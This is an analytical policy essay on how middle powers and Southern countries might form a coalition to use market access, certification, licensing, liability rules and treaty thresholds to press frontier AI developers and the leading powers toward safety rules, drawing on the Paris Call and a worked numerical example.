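Kenya belongs to both the testing network and WAICO, and neither side objects. The network is not part of Pax Silica, and the United States has not publicly complained about Kenya's membership of WAICO. Kenya takes part in the network's joint tests, and its WAICO membership gives it a vote and a claim on some training places. It could try to connect the two bodies, for example by proposing that WAICO adopt the network's published testing methods. China would give up little by agreeing, and WAICO, which has no programme for testing models, would begin to cover it.

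Kenya could also ask each power for something related to safety, such as early access to new models for its own testers. So far, though, the United States and China have competed for partners by offering investment, training and technology, because most governments ask for these. A power that fears losing partners to its rival also has a reason to spread its models faster. A Southern government that bargains well under these conditions may get better terms for joining, while frontier developers in both countries come under more pressure to hurry.

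## Proposals for a coalition without the leading powers

Competition between the United States and China can win Southern governments better offers, but it also pushes developers to hurry. Several researchers and the president of France have suggested that countries not building frontier AI instead agree on rules among themselves, then use their combined markets to press the leading powers or their companies to join.

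### Who would start, and which Southern states they need

Some treaty drafts begin with the leading powers. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The draft would ban using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a model, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably needed. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by unanimity. India could join the treaty but would start without a seat on the council.

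*New AI safety treaty paper out*, which introduces a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, describes a milder rule. Developers could train models above a set amount of compute only under rigorous oversight, including audits of the models and of the developers' information security.

Another team of researchers has designed a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower. They reason that a middle power can neither win the race to superintelligence nor stop it alone, and that without such a treaty it can only ally itself with one of the racers and hope the winner respects its independence. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.

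The coalition would need Southern countries to meet the population requirement. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce about 30% of the world's output, so they could meet the economic requirement without other members. But they have only about 9% of the world's people and would need almost 900 million more. India alone could supply them. Without India, the group could reach the threshold with Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico and a smaller country such as Kenya. Large Southern countries could therefore ask for something in return for joining.

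Some proposals would have middle powers build frontier AI together as well as regulate it. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) summarises a blueprint in which Yoshua Bengio and others made this case to "mid-sized economies". It warns that countries without their own models or computing hardware will have to choose between dependence and weakness. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, an essay from the NUS Asia Research Institute in Singapore, suggests copying CERN, the European physics laboratory where many governments share the cost of equipment that none would buy alone. A joint laboratory would give its members an alternative to American and Chinese models, but it could add a third competitor to the race.

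### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail how countries could use market access to enforce safety rules. Its proposed International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that met agreed minimum standards and regulators able to enforce them.

Suppose Brazil passed certification and the United States failed. Brazil would ban the import and sale of any AI product with any part of its supply chain in the United States. The ban could cover a chatbot trained in Texas and an accounting program from Portugal that relied on it. Certified countries could also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to countries that failed.

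Such trade bans usually suffer from a free-rider problem, because each government would like the others to punish a rule-breaker while its own trade continues. Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans a condition of certification, after a notice period, so that a member such as Brazil would have to write them into its own law. If Brazil stopped enforcing them, it would risk losing its certificate, and other members would then have to refuse Brazilian AI products if it did.

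Governments already use similar methods in aviation, shipping and banking. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list", which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with them. It listed South Africa and Nigeria in February 2023 and removed both in October 2025, after they tightened their laws and enforcement. A certification body can therefore change what fairly large states do. But South Africa had more to lose from the listing than foreign banks did, whereas a middle-power coalition would be using the method on the country that supplies its members' AI.

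Trager and colleagues assumed that countries with advanced AI had begun to regulate it and that the leading regulators would help others catch up. They did not design their scheme for a coalition without the leading powers. They allow for a small group to start and expand later, partly because an agreement ready to go ahead puts pressure on slower, broader talks. If that group left out the United States, it would have to begin by refusing certification to its main supplier.

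### Licences, liability and shared inspectors

The organisation's standards could require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train and release any model whose training used more than a certain amount of compute (Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ calculations as an example). A company would need a second to train such models at all, and would have to show that its security was good enough. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

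Members of a coalition without the United States could license the sale of a finished model in their own countries, even though they could not license a training run in Texas. Kenya's regulator, for example, could ask for test results and a description of the training before anyone sold the model in Nairobi. If forty countries accepted the same licence, the developer would need to prepare only one set of evidence and would find Kenya's request harder to ignore.

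A joint liability law would make Mia Mottley's demand for compensation easier to enforce. If coalition members agreed to enforce each other's judgments, a Barbadian bank that won a case at home against an AI company could collect from the company's income in Paris or São Paulo. The law would also need to make the company hand over its records so that the bank could prove its case.

Aguirre (2026) runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, he asks every country to require licences before companies develop AI systems and again before they release them, and to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also wants executives to face criminal liability if their systems cause significant harm.

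Many poorer countries have too few specialists to check a frontier model. Trager and colleagues therefore propose that the international body inspect companies for any government that asks, while that government keeps the power to punish them. The UN's aviation agency has arranged similar help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan found a serious safety problem, the agency brought in experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train local staff.

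Shared inspectors would also protect poor countries from losing access to AI under the scheme. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that future rules may limit access to powerful AI in countries with inadequate governance. Without shared inspectors, Malawi could lose access for lack of an AI regulator, even if nobody there was building anything dangerous.

The inspectors would have less access to the most important companies, the frontier developers. Trager and colleagues propose that home governments oversee these developers, because an international inspector might leak technical secrets to a rival. A coalition could ask developers to admit its own evaluators in return for permission to sell in member countries, but the US government might forbid them to agree.

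### A treaty that waits for enough members

If a small coalition refused a developer's products, its members would lose nearly as much as they would in a large coalition, but they would put little pressure on the developer. They can avoid this by waiting to refuse the products until the coalition reaches a minimum size. Ghana, for example, could sign the middle-power treaty and keep buying any AI products it wanted until enough other countries had signed. It would also avoid angering Washington while the group was too weak to protect its members.

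The Paris Agreement on climate change used a similar rule. To take effect, it needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It took effect in November 2016, less than a year after governments adopted it, and the United States and China had both joined by then. The AI treaty has a lower threshold so that it can take effect without them.

Once the treaty was in force, members would comprehensively control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. They would also agree in advance on limits for AI research and the penalty for crossing each one. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. Because all members would act at the same time, a superpower would find it harder to blame and punish any one of them.

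The treaty's designers expect that staying outside would cost more as more countries joined, until even a superpower might prefer to join. This seems plausible if the early members are rich and keep their promises. If they are mostly small buyers, a country outside the treaty would lose little trade.

### Macron's condition and the Paris Call

The idea of using market access reached a head of state in November 2026. On 9 November Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers, some by video. They included the leaders of Bahrain and Sierra Leone and Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration that governments and companies could sign.

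Under the Paris Call, developers promise to publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and set up ways to shut them down. Governments and developers promise a common evaluation method covering loss of control and nuclear, biological and cyber misuse. Governments also agree to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The evaluations would build on the work of the testing network that includes Kenya and Singapore.

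Two weeks later, in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that agreeing to the call's principles should be a condition of access to markets. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, dpa-AFX reports.

Macron's condition could apply to each company separately, whereas the certification proposed by Trager and colleagues would shut out every developer in a country that failed it. An American developer could therefore meet Macron's condition even though Trump opposes global rules. That would make the idea far easier to try, because a coalition would only need to persuade companies that want to sell in its markets.

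However, a company could meet the condition just by agreeing to principles. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had already signed the call, so they would not have to do anything new. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable for carrying out the promises and no penalty for breaking them. To affect what a signatory does, governments would have to check something concrete, such as whether outside evaluators had seen a model before its release.

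Macron may be moving toward such a coalition on child safety. He said companies would accept having their models audited and certified before children could use them, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He added that France would support a European regulation and press the Americans, Canadians and others to follow.

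### How large the coalition must be

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has sales of $100 billion a year and keeps $50 billion of that after paying to run its models. A coalition requires outside testing before every major release. The developer could make an extra $9 billion a year by ignoring the rule and releasing its models sooner, but every member would then ban its products.

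The European Union provides 12% of the developer's sales, Japan 4%, India 3%, Brazil 2%, and a group of smaller Southern countries another 3%, for a total of 24%. A ban by all of them would cost the developer $12 billion of profit, more than the $9 billion it would gain by ignoring the rule, so it obeys. The smallest share of sales the coalition needs is the gain from ignoring the rule divided by the profit on all sales. In this example, that is $9 billion divided by $50 billion, or 18%.

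| Members | Share of sales | Profit lost to a ban | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24% | $12 billion | Obeys |
| All except India | 21% | $10.5 billion | Obeys |
| EU and Japan only | 16% | $8 billion | Ignores the rule |
| All except the EU | 12% | $6 billion | Ignores the rule |
| Southern members only | 8% | $4 billion | Ignores the rule |

The EU and Japan need at least some of the Southern members to change the developer's conduct, which the Southern members cannot do alone. If the EU left, the others would be giving up the developer's products without changing its conduct, and they would soon be tempted to leave too. Trager and colleagues warn that departures could cascade in this way, and that losing a few key markets could reduce their strict scheme to one with optional bans, or end it.

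Doubt about enforcement also increases the share of the developer's sales that the coalition needs to represent. If the developer thinks there is only a 60% chance that members will ban its products, its expected loss falls from $12 billion to $7.2 billion, and it ignores the rule. The coalition would then need to represent 30% of the developer's sales. A government that exempts its own hospitals and banks therefore weakens the threat for the whole coalition.

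A developer may value a market for more than its current sales, though. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of one of its paid plans because it wanted them to become regular customers. A ban in India would cost such a company future sales that are not in the table, and would give Indian customers to any competitor that obeyed the rule.

### What members would give up

A ban would also hurt the people who use the products, and events in June 2026 suggest that middle powers badly want access to American models. The US government ordered Anthropic not to let foreign nationals use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that Macron responded with a forceful plea for access. The G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners"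 could use advanced American models.

Yet Macron also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. His argument assumes that customers can buy something else, but Brazil, India and Kenya, which attended parts of the summit as guests, have no frontier models of their own.

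A joint laboratory may eventually be possible, but the cost is daunting. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* puts private American investment in AI at nearly $286 billion in 2025 and forecasts that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. National projects elsewhere are often worth a few billion. Brookings therefore advises middle powers to concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than price.

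A narrower ban would disrupt members less. They could refuse only new models from developers that had broken the rule, and keep the older models that hospitals and schools already used. Competitors that followed the rule could still sell their latest systems, and people could keep running open-weight models. This would work well against one careless company, but poorly if every leading developer refused to comply. Users could get around a ban through a foreign connection, so it would be most effective for large customers such as banks and ministries.

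### Retaliation against coalition members

A leading power could punish the coalition with tariffs or cut off its supply of chips, which the United States already controls for several large Southern countries. It could also offer one member an exemption in exchange for leaving the coalition. A country that depends heavily on American trade might accept before the coalition had organised any help for it.

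Two disputes from 2025 show that such threats don't always succeed. Canada planned to collect a tax on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. Trump broke off trade talks over it on 27 June, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In July he threatened Brazil with a 50% tariff, mainly because its courts were trying his ally Jair Bolsonaro, the former president. But the trial continued, and the court convicted Bolsonaro in September. In November the United States lifted the additional tariffs on Brazilian coffee and beef, which had become expensive for American shoppers.

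Brazil could hold out partly because it sells to many other countries, including China. A small Caribbean state that depends on American tourists would find that harder. The middle-power treaty is meant to help by having all members impose the same penalties at once, but this does not compensate a member that the United States singles out. Richer members could set up a fund for such losses or promise to buy the goods that the United States refused.

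The coalition's strongest leverage would come from its richer members. The Netherlands makes machines that every leading chip factory needs, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential equipment and parts. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that such countries could demand access to American frontier AI by threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. It admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today. The threat is also poorly suited to making AI safer, since carrying it out would help China catch up with the United States.

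### When both rivals prefer to race

The worked example assumes that the developer mainly cares about this year's profit. Suppose that ignoring the rule also raised the developer's chance of winning a lead worth $1 trillion by one percentage point. That increase would be worth $10 billion, and the coalition would need to account for 38% of the developer's sales instead of 18%. If the chance rose by five points, the required share would be 118%, so even the loss of every customer would not be enough to make the developer obey.

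The American and Chinese governments might each prefer an agreement that slowed both countries, but race for national power because each fears the other will. A middle-power coalition does not remove that fear. A rule that affected only American companies could even increase it, since Chinese developers would have more time to catch up.

The proposal for a middle-power treaty responds that a large coalition could use the rivalry to draw both superpowers in. If China joined, it could help the coalition isolate the United States, and if the United States joined, it could help isolate China. Each would then have a reason to join before the other, since the last one outside would face the rest of the world alone. This would work only if the coalition were strong enough for a superpower to want it as an ally, and if members applied the same safety rule to whichever joined.

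They also acknowledge that, although diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough early on, a government that believed superintelligence was close might accept huge temporary losses to get there first. In extreme cases, their treaty would let members treat very dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. *Article XII* of another draft treaty on superintelligence, on the website If Anyone Builds It, is more cautious. Except in emergencies, it would require states to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before taking direct action.

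A threat of force against a nuclear-armed country could cause the war it was meant to prevent. Most Southern governments could not make such a threat credibly, and they would have good reasons to refuse a treaty that might draw them into one. A treaty limited to trade would be weaker, but they could join it at much less risk.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement can succeed without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This addresses the worry that a small state might defect from a treaty between the leading powers, but it is less reassuring for a coalition without those powers, because they have most of the world's AI compute.

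### What governments have done so far

No government is known to have created a certification body, proposed the middle-power treaty or refused a frontier model as part of a joint safety ban. The European Union has come closest to setting conditions for its own market. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers who sell the largest models there to assess and reduce severe risks, wherever they trained the models. The European Commission can ultimately order a model off the market. Southern countries did not help write that law, though they may benefit if a developer makes the same changes everywhere.

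Other steps have been declarations. On 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN's week for world leaders, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission supported the text, according to HeadTopics. The governments behind the Paris Call do not all want a single rule. After the November meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reports.

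At the UN in September 2026, the Congolese foreign minister asked for a greater role in shaping the rules, and the prime minister of Belize warned of inequality and dependence. In their reported remarks, neither asked other countries to join in refusing unsafe models. Mottley came closer to that idea in November with her conditions of sale. Xinhua reports that she also told the Bridgetown summit that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

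A coalition that works by refusing AI products asks many Southern governments to risk losing the access they want most. Its richer members could make joining more attractive by providing shared computing power, help for regulators and approved models at low prices. Trager and colleagues include the sharing of safe AI technology in their plan for this reason, and India and China obtained a similar bargain over ozone when they held out for a fund. No group of middle powers has yet offered to pay for such a bargain on AI.
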